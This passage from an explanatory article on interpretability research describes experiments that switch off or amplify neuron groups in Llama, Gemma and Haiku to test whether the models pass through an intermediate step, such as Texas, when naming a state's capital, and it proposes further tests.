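With ADAG, Arora and colleagues set every neuron in a group to zero, so they didn't have to choose how strongly to intervene. Zeroing most of the 64 groups had little effect on Llama's answer to the Dallas question. Zeroing three of them had effects that fit the groups' labels.

| Group switched off | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | 96.5% |
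| C2, "capital city first token" | Texas | 93.4% |
| C44, "Dallas Texas" | Austin | 52.7% |
| C59, which suppresses southern capitals | Austin | 98.4% |

Switching off an arbitrary group usually doesn't change the answer, so the many groups with little effect serve as a rough control. However, they are not matched to the effective groups in size or activity.

Without C44, the second most likely answer was "Oklahoma", at 22.1%. This is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a state next to Texas. The model still seems to be selecting a capital from the right region, as we would expect if it had lost information about the place but not about the question.

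Removing C59 more than doubles the odds of "Austin", from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1, although the change in probability looks negligible. Removing C44 instead lowers the odds to about 1.1 to 1.

"Austin" remains the top answer when C44 is zeroed. Other groups may contain more neurons for Texas, a backup may take over, or a direct path may supply the rest. Zeroing one group at a time doesn't distinguish these possibilities. In the earlier steering experiment, suppressing Texas did change the top answer, but that experiment used different neurons and allowed stronger interventions, so the two results don't conflict.

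#### Suppressing and amplifying the place in Gemma

Patel and colleagues tested the groups for the intermediate place across their questions about states and countries. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the question correctly. Because the two strengths were fixed and the direction of each effect was predictable, this is good evidence that these groups influence the answer in more than a single example.

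The finding for wrong answers suggests that Gemma sometimes represents the right place too weakly to answer with its capital. But amplifying a group that promotes all words related to Germany would also make "Berlin" more likely. Patel and colleagues measured the probability of the answer, which doesn't show whether the place group acts through a later group for the capital.

### When models go straight to the answer

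Haiku's shortcut fits the broader pattern that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, where an intermediate answer was visible in some two-step tasks but not in others. Two of their 18 tasks were similar to the Dallas question. The model had to name the capital of the country containing a given landmark in one and a given park in the other.

Unlike the Dallas question, their prompts usually did not say what the relation was. Each contained ten pairs of inputs and answers, followed by a new input. For example, a prompt might pair landmarks with capitals without using the words "country" or "capital". Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relation out because naming the steps could push the model towards the two-step route. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" names both steps, so Haiku may rely on Texas more here than it would after a list of cities paired with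 capitals. Running the California swap on such a list would test this.

We can infer little from a correct answer about how the model reached it. Across tasks, the strength of the trace left by the intermediate answer explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. The trace was clearer on average when the model answered correctly, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found little evidence that this difference was causal.

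How well a single fixed vector mapped the inputs' embeddings to the answers was a better predictor of the route. In the other models Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters, a close match again went with a weaker trace. The closeness of the match accounted for an average of 66% of the variation between tasks.

For state capitals, one such vector would have to lead from both Dallas and Houston to Austin, which it can do accurately only if the two cities have similar embeddings. If cities in the same state don't have similar embeddings, this kind of direct step will work poorly, but a model could still have neurons that store individual pairs such as Dallas and Austin.

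Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models handle a relation directly when pretraining has given them a good representation of it, and otherwise combine simpler relations. This would explain why models take different routes on tasks that look alike. But their traces can't measure how much each route contributes to a single answer, because a model can recall "Texas" without using it.

### The tests that are still missing

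To find out how much of the Dallas group's effect on the answer passes through the Texas group, researchers could switch off the Dallas group, hold the Texas group at its original activity and measure the "say Austin" group. Any drop in the "say Austin" group's activity would come from routes that bypass the Texas group. In Llama, they would first need to find a group that responds to Dallas but not to other places in Texas.

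Testing whether the second step really combines Texas and "say a capital" requires another experiment. Researchers would turn the two groups on and off in all four combinations and calculate their interaction from the activity of "say Austin".

The inhibition experiments on Haiku can't replace this test, partly because they push transcoder features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and these features are never negative in ordinary use. Under the OR rule from the car example, setting one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough. Setting it to −1 lowers the output to 0, so the later group would wrongly seem to need both inputs. Researchers could avoid this by setting features to values they take in real questions, such as the Texas group's activity in a question about Oakland.

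Researchers would also have to repeat the tests on cities that are seldom mentioned with their state's capital. If a direct association between a city and a capital develops because their names occur together, it should be weaker for Fort Smith and Little Rock than for Dallas and Austin, and more of the effect should pass through the state. Arora and colleagues and Patel and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could start from the existing questions.
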